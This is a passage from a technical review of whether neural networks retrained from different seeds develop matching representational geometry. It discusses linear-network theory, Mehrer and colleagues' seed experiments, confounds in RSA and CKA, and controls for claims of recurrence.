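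On this account, a long, noisy run could remove the effects of large starting weights. But the proof assumes that training reaches a global minimum, that the remaining errors are independent of the inputs, and that the weak pressure has had time to act. The geometry this pressure selects also generally differs from the smallest-norm geometry. Ziyin and Chuang list weight decay, a penalty on large weights, among the things that break the alignment they describe. This is compatible with Saxe and colleagues' result because Ziyin and Chuang's networks can have different depths and receive differently transformed inputs. For two runs with the same architecture and data, smallest-norm solutions still share their geometry layer by layer.

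### What noise does to the solutions

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer linear networks with any training data, including data with input directions that never vary or are irrelevant to the task. It distinguishes four classes of exact solution by what each minimises.

| Class | Minimises, besides training error | Do the data fix the hidden similarity matrix? |
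|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |

Solutions in the first two classes can have almost any hidden geometry. For a task with 16 items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solved it exactly while the hidden responses formed the shape of an elephant. The other two classes each have a unique similarity matrix. These two matrices are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and differ otherwise. In the three-input example, minimising the representation norm gives distances of 2.11, 0.90 and 1.73 instead of 2.24, 1 and 2. Two runs that minimise different quantities can therefore have slightly different geometries.

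Braun and colleagues then tested how this affects RSA. They moved pairs of networks at random through the solutions of a small regression task and correlated their Euclidean RDMs at each of 100 steps. The correlation was constant when both networks stayed within the two minimum-norm classes, but it fluctuated unpredictably when either was a least-squares solution, even if both networks computed the same function throughout. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different functions. A high score is also weak evidence that they compute the same function, because W₂ can change without affecting the hidden layer.

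Noise might be expected to favour one geometry over the others, but this depends on where the noise enters. For random noise added to the inputs, Braun and colleagues show that the expected error is

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Only the product W₂W₁ appears, so G cancels again, and all three solutions in the earlier table are equally robust. The same goes for error on new data, which also depends only on the product. Equal test accuracy therefore gives no reason to expect equal geometry in these networks.

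Noise in the weights acts differently, because W₂ can amplify an error in W₁, and the hidden responses multiply any error in W₂. With suitably scaled noise in both layers, the expected error rises with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², which only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. In the three-input example, an error of 0.1 in the first weight of W₁ changes the output for e₁ by 0.2 in the first solution and by 0.8 in the third. The same error in the first weight of W₂ changes the output by 0.2 and 0.05 respectively, so the third solution is slightly less sensitive to errors in W₂ but much more sensitive overall. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure for this kind of robustness could be one reason why separate networks, and brains, arrive at similar geometry. They describe it as a bias that some systems have, and warn against assuming it without evidence.

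### What changes with a ReLU

Part of the three-input example also holds for a network with a ReLU after its first layer. The hidden responses in the first and third solutions are never negative, so the ReLU does not change them, and the two networks still produce the same outputs with different geometry. In general, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's function.

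The rotated solution, however, fails. Its response to e₂ is (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71), so the second layer produces (1, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). With a ReLU, the hidden layer can't be rotated arbitrarily without changing the network's output. The conclusion that units' tuning is undetermined up to rotation therefore applies only to linear networks. Two runs of a ReLU network could in principle have matching units, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they will.

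Small weights do not guarantee matching geometry in nonlinear networks either. They still fix the scale of each ReLU unit, because the sum of squared weights is lowest when the unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. But the linear proof starts from a formula for every exact solution, and Braun and colleagues note that a full description of the solutions is out of reach for nonlinear networks in general. In the XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues, training reached more than one geometry on the same task.

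Experiments can still check whether nonlinear networks have comparable freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, starting from small weights. They then altered it so that its hidden responses to 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the digit it predicted for any training image.

They also trained networks from eight random starts and made altered copies that computed the same function on the training data. Some copies had rescaled units, some had extra units with no outgoing weights, some had duplicated units, and some had different weights on input directions that never vary in the training images. Input noise harmed only the copies with different weights on those input directions. Weight noise harmed the other three kinds, but it harmed those with duplicated units least because the duplicates partly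 averaged out the noise. These results agree well with the linear theory, but they come from comparing trained networks with deliberately altered copies, so they don't show how much networks trained normally from different seeds would differ.

The link between economy and robustness is less general. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks whose units feed back into one another and that must reproduce a number after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in a single persistent pattern of activity, and gradient descent from small weights finds a similar solution. Minimising total activity instead favours passing the number along a chain of many patterns that amplify it just before it is due. The networks with the least activity were also the most sensitive to noise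 in their units.

In nonlinear recurrent networks, *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions to the same task, though they came from only a handful of mechanisms. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) deliberately searched for alternatives by penalising each new network if earlier ones could linearly predict its activity. The resulting networks solved the standard tasks with a different geometry that ordinary training tends not to find.

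## Ten image classifiers that differ only in their starting weights

The theory of linear networks establishes that two networks can compute the same function with different geometries, but it does not predict how much those geometries differ after ordinary training. Mehrer and colleagues measured this in 2020, in the study that first used RSA to compare networks trained from different seeds. Their networks are small by current standards, but later studies have reused the design.

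The researchers trained ten copies each of two convolutional networks, the nine-layer All-CNN-C and the seven-layer All-CNN-7, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained every copy of a network on the same images in the same order, so the copies differed only in their starting weights. Changing the random seed often changes more than this, because the seed commonly sets the order of the training data too. Copies of the same network reached similar accuracy, from 84.4% to 85.9% for All-CNN-C and from 77.6% to 78.95% for All-CNN-7.

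The 1,000 test images included 100 from each category. For each network, the researchers calculated the representational consistency of all 45 pairs of copies at every layer, using correlation distance for the RDMs.

### Agreement falls with depth

The first layers of different copies had very similar geometry, and the similarity fell in later layers. Mehrer's team found the same pattern in ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network that they trained on ImageNet photographs to an average accuracy of 58.1%. Consistency is a squared correlation, so the last column of the table gives the approximate correlation.

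| Network | Layer | Consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | last layer | 44% | 0.67 |
| All-CNN-7 | lowest value, in the deep layers | 71% | 0.84 |
| AlexNet | fc6, the first fully connected layer | 62% | 0.79 |
| AlexNet | penultimate layer | 84% | 0.92 |

AlexNet's consistency is lowest at fc6 and then rises, so the fall is not steady in every network. The table also does not show that larger networks are more consistent, because AlexNet differed in more than size. It was trained on different images, with many more categories to learn, and with dropout, which raised consistency in All-CNN-C.

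In the later layers of All-CNN-C, a layer's RDM resembled those of other layers in the same copy more than those of the same layer in other copies. This is compatible with the finding by Kornblith and colleagues that their measure almost always matched a layer to the one at the same depth in a retrained network. They looked for the best match only within the other network, so a layer could match the right depth there and still be more similar to its neighbours in its own network.

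To judge the size of the seed's effect, Mehrer and colleagues also varied the training images. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves with the same ten categories but no images in common, trained five networks on each half, and compared each network with the one from the other half that had the same starting weights. Consistency fell with depth about as much as it had when only the starting weights differed, so changing the seed mattered roughly as much as replacing every training image with another from the same category. The comparison is approximate because it involves only five pairs, and these networks were trained on half as many images as the earlier ones.

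Each network in the main experiment belongs to nine pairs, so the 45 scores are not independent either. One unusual network would lower all nine of its scores. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) applies the ten-run design to language models. It allows for this dependence by recalculating the average ten times, leaving out a different model each time.

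### What a single network can be used for

Mehrer and colleagues wrote for neuroscientists, who often compare a single trained network with brain recordings. They recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and basing conclusions on a group, since how well one network fits the brain could depend on its starting weights.

How much this matters depends partly on the layer. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with recordings from V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. Among AlexNet's layers, layer 3 predicted V4 best. Consistency at that layer was above 0.95 in Mehrer's experiment, so a different seed is less likely to change the conclusions there than at fc6.

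A summary score can also be stable across seeds even when the geometry varies. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained networks from five seeds with each of several learning rules and correlated their RDMs with human fMRI data. In the early visual areas V1 and V2, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.001 and 0.006. The untrained network's advantage over the conventionally trained one in V1 was 0.031, too large for the seed to plausibly explain. In a higher area, the inferior temporal cortex, the choice of test images caused much more uncertainty than the seed. But all the correlations in that area were below 0.01, and two networks can both resemble a brain region slightly and still differ greatly from each other.

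### Class centres recur better than single images

A classifier has to separate the categories, but its training objective says little about how far apart they should be or how the images within each should be arranged. Either could vary between copies. To find out which did, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to the 100 test images in each category and computed a new RDM from the ten averages, or class centres. These are the consistencies in the last layer of All-CNN-C:

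| | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Class centres | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| All single images | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The distances from the cat category to the dog and truck categories were largely consistent across the copies, but the distance between a particular cat image and a particular dog image was much less consistent.

Averaging 100 responses might produce agreement by itself, because it removes the peculiarities of single images. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation with the images sorted into random groups instead of categories. The consistency of these groups' centres varied widely (95% interval 0.14 to 0.81) but was reliably below 0.88, so the agreement between class centres depends on the categories.

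When the researchers used only distances between images of the same category, consistency fell with depth about as much as it did for the full RDM. These within-category distances can hardly explain the 0.44 on their own, because they make up only 49,500 of the 499,500 distances. But an image's position within its own category also affects the other 450,000 distances, which are between images from different categories. For example, a cat on the side of its cluster nearest the trucks is closer to every truck than a cat on the far side.

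Euclidean distance gives higher consistency partly because it includes response strength. If a photograph produces an unusually strong response in every copy, it is far from most other photographs in every copy, so a whole row of the RDM agrees even if the patterns of response differ. Scaling all responses to the same length before computing Euclidean distances removes this effect, and consistency was lower when Mehrer and colleagues did this. Consistency still fell with depth under every distance they tried, including one that compared only response strength.

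They also measured how tightly each layer groups images by category. Their clustering index is

(across − within) / (across + within),

where "across" is the average distance between images from different categories and "within" is the average distance between images from the same one. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the index is 0.5. Across the layers of All-CNN-C, the index and the consistency had a correlation of −0.92, so the layers that separated the categories best were also the ones that differed most between copies. With only nine layers, and with both quantities changing steadily with depth, this correlation says little about cause.

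These results give some reason to expect coarse specialisation to recur. A part that responds to a broad group of categories depends on distinctions between class centres, and those distinctions recur. There is less reason to expect this of a part that responds to, say, cats seen from behind. But the experiment compared whole layers and did not test individual modules or units. As with the rotated linear networks, layers could have a consistency of 0.88 even if no unit in one network had a counterpart in another.

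### Dropout raises consistency

If different seeds produce different geometries because the training objective constrains them too little, adding a constraint should make the geometries more similar. Mehrer and colleagues tested this with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely too much on any of them. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C at each of nine dropout rates from 0 to 0.8.

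The last layer's consistency rose from 44% without dropout to 64.7% at a dropout rate of 0.6. The researchers then also left dropout on during testing, computed ten RDMs for each network with different units switched off, and averaged them. This raised consistency to 67.8%, the highest value they obtained, though about a third of the variance was still not shared between networks.

Dropout also tightened the clusters. Mehrer argues that this raised consistency because the class centres already agree across networks, so moving images towards their centres makes the full RDMs agree as well. At a dropout rate of 0.8 the clusters were even tighter, but the consistency of the centres had fallen from 0.88 to 0.74, and overall consistency fell with it.

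Tighter clusters went with lower consistency across layers but with higher consistency across moderate dropout rates, so clustering alone does not determine consistency. Dropout may lead the networks to arrange the images within a category more similarly. Or those arrangements may still differ but contribute less to the RDM because the clusters are smaller, which is all that Mehrer's explanation requires.

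Neural collapse is the extreme case of tight clustering. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, describe it as a late stage of training in which the last layer's responses to images of the same class become nearly identical. If collapse were complete on the test images, every distance in the RDM would be either zero or the distance between two class centres, and the arrangement of images within a class would no longer matter. The low consistency in All-CNN-C's last layer means its responses to test images were still far from complete collapse.

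### Training moves the copies apart

Mehrer and colleagues also compared the copies of All-CNN-C during training. The last layer's consistency was high after the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy rose. Across training stages, consistency and test accuracy correlated at −0.91. After about 50 of the 350 passes, each copy's geometry was fairly stable and remained distinct from the others'. The consistency of the class centres followed a similar course at a higher level.

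Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, by contrast, developed nearly identical geometry when trained from tiny starting weights. Mehrer's networks met neither condition for that result, since they were nonlinear and started with weights of ordinary size.

Some of the early agreement between copies of All-CNN-C may come from the images themselves rather than from learning. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, and found some patterns of response common to all of them. Photographs have regularities that even random filters pass on, and the shared patterns mostly reflected simple features such as gradual changes in brightness. If the same is true of All-CNN-C, training would replace geometry that comes from the photographs with learned geometry, which recurs less closely. Comparing the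 trained copies with untrained ones, as a null baseline, would help to separate the two sources of agreement.

### A few shared directions in larger networks

Chen and Bonner also trained ResNet-18 from 20 seeds on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They scored each principal component of a layer's responses separately, rather than giving the whole layer one score. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the response space, ordered by how much the responses vary along them. For 872 photographs, the researchers used linear regression to predict each component's values from another copy's responses. A component's universality is the median correlation between the predicted and actual values across all the other copies.

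Most of the 36,596 components had universality near 0, while a small subset had scores close to 1. These mostly low scores are compatible with Mehrer's higher consistency values, because Chen and Bonner kept every component, including those with hardly any variance, and counted them all equally. An RDM mostly reflects the components with the largest variance. These also tended to be the most universal, although some of the ten largest had much lower universality than others. Two copies can therefore have similar RDMs even if most of their components have no counterpart.

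The two studies differ more seriously on depth. Chen and Bonner found similar distributions of universality in all the layers they sampled, and some highly universal components even in the deepest. Their method is more lenient in one respect. It predicts each component from all the layers of the other copy at once, so a component counts as shared even if the other copy computes it at a different depth. They also kept only each channel's strongest response in the image, which discards differences in position. The result means that deep layers can share some directions almost perfectly while their overall geometry differs, but given these choices of method, it doesn't refute the fall in consistency.

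The distinction between categories and single images also appears in a much larger set of networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 162 vision models with different architectures, training data and objectives. For each model, they computed the similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects and reduced these to 50 dimensions, on each of which every photograph has a weight of zero or more. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair dimensions across models, then scored each dimension by its average agreement with the dimensions it was paired with, corrected for chance.

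About 78% of the variance in the most widely shared tenth of dimensions was between object categories, while about 71% of the variance in the least shared tenth was within them. These figures suggest that Mehrer's finding about class centres is not specific to small networks trained on ten categories. They do not measure the effect of the seed, because the models in this study are not reruns of the same network with different seeds.

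Mahner and colleagues also found limits to the agreement. The highest score was 0.54, while repeating the analysis on a single model gave a median of 0.84, so instability in the analysis cannot explain all of the disagreement. Dimensions that few other models shared were also about as important as widely shared ones for reproducing a model's own similarity table.

### More constraints bring deep layers closer

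Newer experiments support Mehrer's suggestion that the objective leaves too much open. In *TextTeacher*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers on ImageNet. Some networks learned only to predict each image's category, while others also learned to match a language model's numerical representation of the image's caption. After training, the researchers removed the part that handled the text and compared independent runs with CKA.

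The captions made the deeper layers more similar across runs and the early layers slightly less similar. The effect was stronger in the outputs of the attention layers than in those of other layers. Captions can distinguish between images with the same category label, such as two photographs of dogs, so they add information about how images within a category should be arranged. Mehrer's copies differed most in this arrangement. However, CKA gives one score for the whole layer, so the experiment does not establish that the increase in similarity occurred within categories.

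*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a similar effect outside image classification. Networks trained on a single task could differ noticeably between seeds, and CKA between seeds rose with the number of tasks. Extra tasks and captions, like dropout, make networks more consistent across seeds, but the studies use different measures, so the sizes of the improvements can't be compared.

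### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised training provides a stricter test of whether the shared category structure comes from the labels. Self-supervised networks learn from images without category labels, for example by recognising that two altered versions of a photograph have the same source. If class centres agreed only because every copy had learned the same labels, the agreement should weaken or disappear in these networks.

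Chen and Bonner give some evidence that it would not disappear. They compared nine networks with the same architecture but different objectives, including object classification and self-supervised tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles. They computed one RDM from the 100 most universal components of the penultimate layers and another from the meanings of the images' captions. The correlation between the two was 0.37, compared with 0.00 when they used the 100 least universal components. Networks with different objectives can therefore share semantic structure, but this comparison is between objectives rather than seeds.

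*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) did vary the seed, but only in the final stage of training. It took a network pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method, and trained it further on bird photographs with two different seeds. The visual concepts in the two versions had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 between networks pretrained with different self-supervised methods. Both DINO versions began this stage with the same learned weights, so the 0.89 probably overstates how similar two complete training runs would be.

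In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) released full reruns of a vision transformer on ImageNet. They trained it from seven seeds with labels and from three seeds with SimCLR, another self-supervised method. They compared the runs' accuracy and weights, but because of permutation symmetry, distances between weights cannot settle whether specialisation recurs. RDMs from the released models could be compared directly with Mehrer's results, although three self-supervised runs give only three pairs.

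## Networks with known features, and what a similarity score misses

Most lemons are both yellow and lemon-shaped, so two networks can group photographs of fruit in the same way even if one relies on colour and the other on shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this problem by making images in which the features varied independently. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks, to name just one of the three features. They then compared the networks by RSA, using correlation distance and Pearson's correlation, on ten images of each of the 1,000 combinations.

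| Pair of networks | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615 to 0.632 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394 to 0.420 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0.542 to 0.702 |

Two networks that had both learned to recognise textures scored as less similar than two networks that had learned nothing. Networks trained on one task also resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another task. Two runs may therefore correlate at 0.6 without sharing any learned structure, or at only 0.4 despite having learned the same things.

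These numbers are less direct evidence about the effect of the seed than they look. Hermann and Lampinen kept the starting weights of their image networks fixed and trained on five different splits of the data, so their runs may differ in training images rather than seed. The averages also appear to pool comparisons between different layers and between the two architectures, although layer and architecture both mattered much less than the task.

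The networks were more consistent in which features they mainly represented. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, networks of both architectures mainly represented colour. When shape and texture both did, they mainly represented shape. This order matched how easily a linear classifier could read the three features from an untrained network. Texture, the hardest to read, also produced the lowest agreement between runs.

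Agreement on hard features is low partly because there are more ways to compute them. Hermann and Lampinen give the example of XOR with two hidden units. In one solution, the first unit is on when at least one input is on, and the second when both are. In the other solution, each unit is on when its own input is the only one on. The first solution gives 01 and 10 the same response and puts 00 and 11 furthest apart, while the second does the reverse. The other four distances are equal in both solutions, so the two Euclidean RDMs have a correlation of −0.79, although both networks compute XOR perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that larger networks contain units of both kinds, which would keep their correlations positive.

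### How an easy feature can dominate an RDM

Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on 32-bit strings. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one that required XOR. Networks trained to report both features had nearly the same geometry as networks trained to report only the easy one.

A hypothetical layer with two units shows how this can happen. Unit 1 outputs 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and unit 2 outputs 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. The next layer can recover both features perfectly from the signs. The table compares Euclidean distances in this layer with those in two layers that each represent only one feature.

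| The two inputs differ in | Both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| the easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| both features | 6.32 | 6 | 2 |

If all four kinds of pair are equally common, the first layer's distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with those of the easy-only layer and 0.22 with those of the hard-only layer. A retrained network could therefore lack the hard feature and still score 0.96 against the original.

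The nine-to-one imbalance in the invented layer is realistic. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report the value of one input (easy) and whether the sum of four others was odd (hard). The networks learned both perfectly. In the version that *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer and the hard one for about 5%.

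The hard feature accounted for little of the variance in the layer's responses, but the networks still used it. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the responses along the direction that encoded it, the networks changed their answers about the hard feature but not about the easy one. An analyst who kept only the two largest principal components would have found the easy feature intact but missed the hard one, which took at least four components to recover.

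The 2024 experiments included an RSA comparison with five seeds for each pair of features. Two networks that both computed hard features could appear less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The 2025 paper reports the same for networks trained on several tasks at once. Those trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

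Learning order explains part of the bias. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The gap closed only when the researchers also counted every pattern of the inputs relevant to the hard feature, because networks can compute that feature in different ways. Frequency mattered too. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. But the bias isn't universal. ResNets trained to name the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn.

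RSA is therefore weakest at detecting the finer kinds of specialisation. A module that handles something rare or difficult is likely to contribute little to a whole layer's RDM, whether or not the module recurs across runs.

### Agreement that comes from the test images

Two images with similar pixels tend to produce similar responses in any network, trained or not, especially in the early layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats this similarity between inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two networks look related. In a test on the first layer of ResNet-18 with 20 images, two networks randomised by adding large noise to every weight had a CKA of 0.99. A network pretrained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95.

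Their correction subtracts from each network's table of similarities or distances the part that the input images predict. If K is that table and K⁰ is the same kind of table computed from the raw images, the corrected table is

dK = K − αK⁰, where α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².

Here α is the number that makes αK⁰ fit K best by least squares. Suppose the squared distances between three images are 1, 2 and 3 in the raw pixels, 2, 4 and 7 in network A, and 1, 3 and 3 in network B. Then α is 2.21 for A and 1.14 for B, and subtracting αK⁰ leaves −0.21, −0.43 and 0.36 for A and −0.14, 0.71 and −0.43 for B. The subtraction lowers Spearman's correlation between the networks from 0.87 to −1. Three distances prove nothing, but the example shows how the similarity between two networks can come entirely from the images.

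Deconfounded RSA correlates the corrected tables directly. Deconfounded CKA needs an extra step because subtraction can leave a table with negative eigenvalues, which CKA does not allow. Cui and colleagues remove the negative eigenvalues and rescale the rest. After the correction, CKA fell to 0.43 for the randomised pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scored higher.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They counted how many of the 50 pairs were clearly more similar than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks in two ways and averaged the results over eight blocks of layers.

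| Measure | Random by added noise | Random by shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 24% | 41% |
| Deconfounded CKA | 50% | 51% |
| RSA | 2% | 15% |
| Deconfounded RSA | 25% | 26% |

Nearly all the gains came from the first four blocks. In the deeper ones, hardly any pair could be distinguished from the random networks under any of the four measures. Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different categories may really differ there, but also that a simple subtraction may not capture what many nonlinear layers do to the input. Specialisation for categories is most likely in the deeper layers, where the correction helps least. The correction can also remove similarity that the networks learned. If two runs both learn to separate yellow objects from blue ones, some of that shared learning will coincide with pixel similarity and be subtracted too.

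Properties of the test images other than pixel similarity can also produce agreement. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed two systems that process their inputs by different rules. The similarity of two responses depends on the straight-line distance between the inputs in one system and on the angle between them in the other. For a set of birds and bicycles, distance and angle happened to vary together, and the systems' geometries correlated strongly. For a set of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle did not vary together, and the correlation between the geometries was low, although neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect and the second a modulation effect.

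Their main target is the comparison of networks with brains. Two runs of one architecture on the same data are less likely to work by different rules, so the mimic effect is probably a smaller problem when comparing them. The modulation effect still applies in full, because a recurrence score measured on one set of images may not hold for another.

One extreme image can change a score. In the four-image example with the cat and the car swapped, adding a fifth image that produces the response (40, 0) in both systems raises CKA from 0.26 to 0.98 and Spearman's correlation from −0.03 to 0.77. CKA is more vulnerable to such images because it multiplies the similarities themselves, while Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks of the distances.

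### Agreement that comes from chance and selection

As in the four-image example, CKA is above zero on average even for networks with unrelated responses. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate this baseline for two independent layers whose units are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. With d₁ and d₂ units and n images, the sum of the squared covariances between the layers' units averages

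d₁d₂/(n − 1).

Each covariance is zero on average, but its square is not, and CKA sums these squares over many pairs of units in wide layers. For two unrelated layers of d units each, tested on n images, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 units, this gives 0.5 for 1,000 images and 0.09 for 10,000. The baseline is lower in most real layers, because their responses vary mainly along a few directions. RSA's correlation has no such offset, but when there are few images, a single shuffle of them can still give a value well above zero.

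The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose is a permutation null, which extends the usual RSA test, shuffling the image labels, to any similarity measure. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one)/(K + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, the p-value is 0.001. The shuffles also give a threshold, such as the score that only 5% of them exceed. The calibrated score is zero up to this threshold and is rescaled above it so that perfect similarity still scores 1.

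Selection also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. If chance scores have mean μ and a spread of at most σ, the expected maximum over M pairs can be as high as μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. Going from 81 pairs (nine layers each) to 2,500 (fifty each) raises the second term by about a third. The null therefore has to repeat the selection. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies each shuffle to all the layers of a network at once and then takes the maximum, as it does for the real data. Likewise, a study that pairs experts with the Hungarian algorithm should rerun the algorithm on every shuffle, because the best pairing of unrelated experts will also score higher than a random one.

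Gröger and colleagues applied their method to claims that networks trained on images and on text converge as they grow. The convergence suggested by CKA and similar global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. The study compared different models, not retrained copies of one model, so the result doesn't carry over to networks that differ only in their random seed. Raw CKA scores for wide layers and few images are still suspect for the same reason. Measures that focus on close neighbours can also need more images to give stable results. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilised with 10,000 ImageNet images, while the version of CKA most sensitive to small distances needed 30,000.

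A permutation null does not control for the confounder that Cui and colleagues identified, because shuffling destroys every link between the two networks' responses, including the link that comes from pixel similarity. Two untrained networks with a correlation of 0.6 over thousands of images would easily pass the test.

### What can be said for RSA

Part of this criticism applies to the final score and not to the RDM. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) argues that the full table of distances captures what any linear readout could extract, provided the noise is equal in all directions. In the invented two-unit layer, for example, the RDM records the hard feature as a distance of 2 between inputs that differ in nothing else. The feature is lost only when a single correlation summarises the table. Restricting the comparison to pairs with the same easy feature raises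 the correlation with the hard-only layer from 0.22 to 1. Mehrer and colleagues did something similar when they compared distances within categories. But knowing which feature to hold fixed is easy with made-up images and much harder with photographs.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compared representations by mapping one onto the other with rotations, rescaled rotations and more general affine maps. As similarity approached 1, the two representations almost certainly supported nearly the same accuracy. But representations that supported the same accuracy did not necessarily have high similarity, as in Braun and colleagues' linear networks. The near-certainty also applies only to scores close to 1, and the deeper layers in Mehrer's networks scored well below that.

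Networks with similar representational geometry can still behave quite differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how two language models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, represent 21 emotions. Their RDMs had a Spearman correlation of 0.813, yet on one measure of compliance Qwen scored 0.80 and Llama 0.20. A model's compliance need not depend on its geometry of emotions, so this difference isn't a failure of RSA. It is a reason to draw only those conclusions from a similarity score that the inputs used to compute it can support.

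Lampinen and colleagues don't reject RSA either, because the easy feature does drive part of the network's behaviour. A network that computes both features resembles one that computes only the easy feature because they share that computation. On this view, a high score between runs is good evidence that some of the computation recurs, but not that all of it does. They doubt that a better measure would solve the problem. Cosine similarity showed much the same bias in their experiments, and even soft matching relies on correlations between units, which depend on how much of each unit's variance a feature explains. A measure that ignored variance altogether would give as much weight to noise as to features.

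### Controls for a claim of recurrence

A study's claim that the parts of a network have similar RDMs after retraining would be much more convincing with five controls, each of which addresses a different alternative explanation.

- Untrained networks show how much agreement comes from the test images and the architecture. The study should compute the same score between untrained copies with different seeds and report how far the trained copies exceed it. A trained score no higher than this baseline is not proof that nothing recurs, as the texture networks show, but it can't support a claim of recurrence on its own.
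- A permutation null rules out chance agreement, including the kind that wide layers, small image sets and the choice of the best match produce.
- Comparing similarity between runs with similarity within a run tests whether parts correspond. If an expert resembles its partner in another run at 0.8 but also resembles the other experts in its own run at 0.8, the runs share a general geometry, and there is no evidence that this expert's role has recurred.
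- Several distance measures rule out a result that depends on one measure's blind spot, such as response strength. They offer less protection against a dominant easy feature. Hermann and Lampinen got similar results with correlation distance, Euclidean distance and CKA.
- Held-out inputs rule out a match that fits the peculiarities of the images used to find it. A study can pair the experts on one set of images and score the pairs on another. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* goes further and resamples both the inputs and the subjects, which here would be the training runs, to estimate whether a conclusion would hold for new ones. Resampling cannot stand in for kinds of image that the original set lacks, so the modulation effect calls for a second set of a different kind.

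A network that has lost a weakly represented feature could pass all five. To detect the loss, researchers have to test for the feature directly in every run, either by training a classifier to read it from the responses or by removing a module and measuring which errors increase. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually use the same variance-based analyses to help choose what to remove, so even these tests tend to cover only features that someone already suspected were there.

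## Experts in vision models retrained from ten seeds

Comparing whole layers doesn't show whether the parts of a layer take on the same roles in every run. To compare the parts, Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained vision mixture-of-experts models with 4, 8 or 16 experts, ten of each size from different seeds, and used RSA to compare all the experts from models of the same size. The experts fell into two broad groups, one responding most strongly to animals and other organic things and the other mostly to artificial objects.

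This is reasonable evidence that a coarse division of images recurs, although it lacks some of the usual checks. It does not show that each of the sixteen experts in one run has a counterpart in the other nine runs.

### The network and its training

The network is a ResNet with five blocks of convolutional layers, followed by a three-layer readout that turns their output into a short list of numbers. Every image passes through the first three blocks. The router then selects two experts, each with its own version of the last two blocks and the readout. The network's output is the weighted sum of the two experts' outputs.

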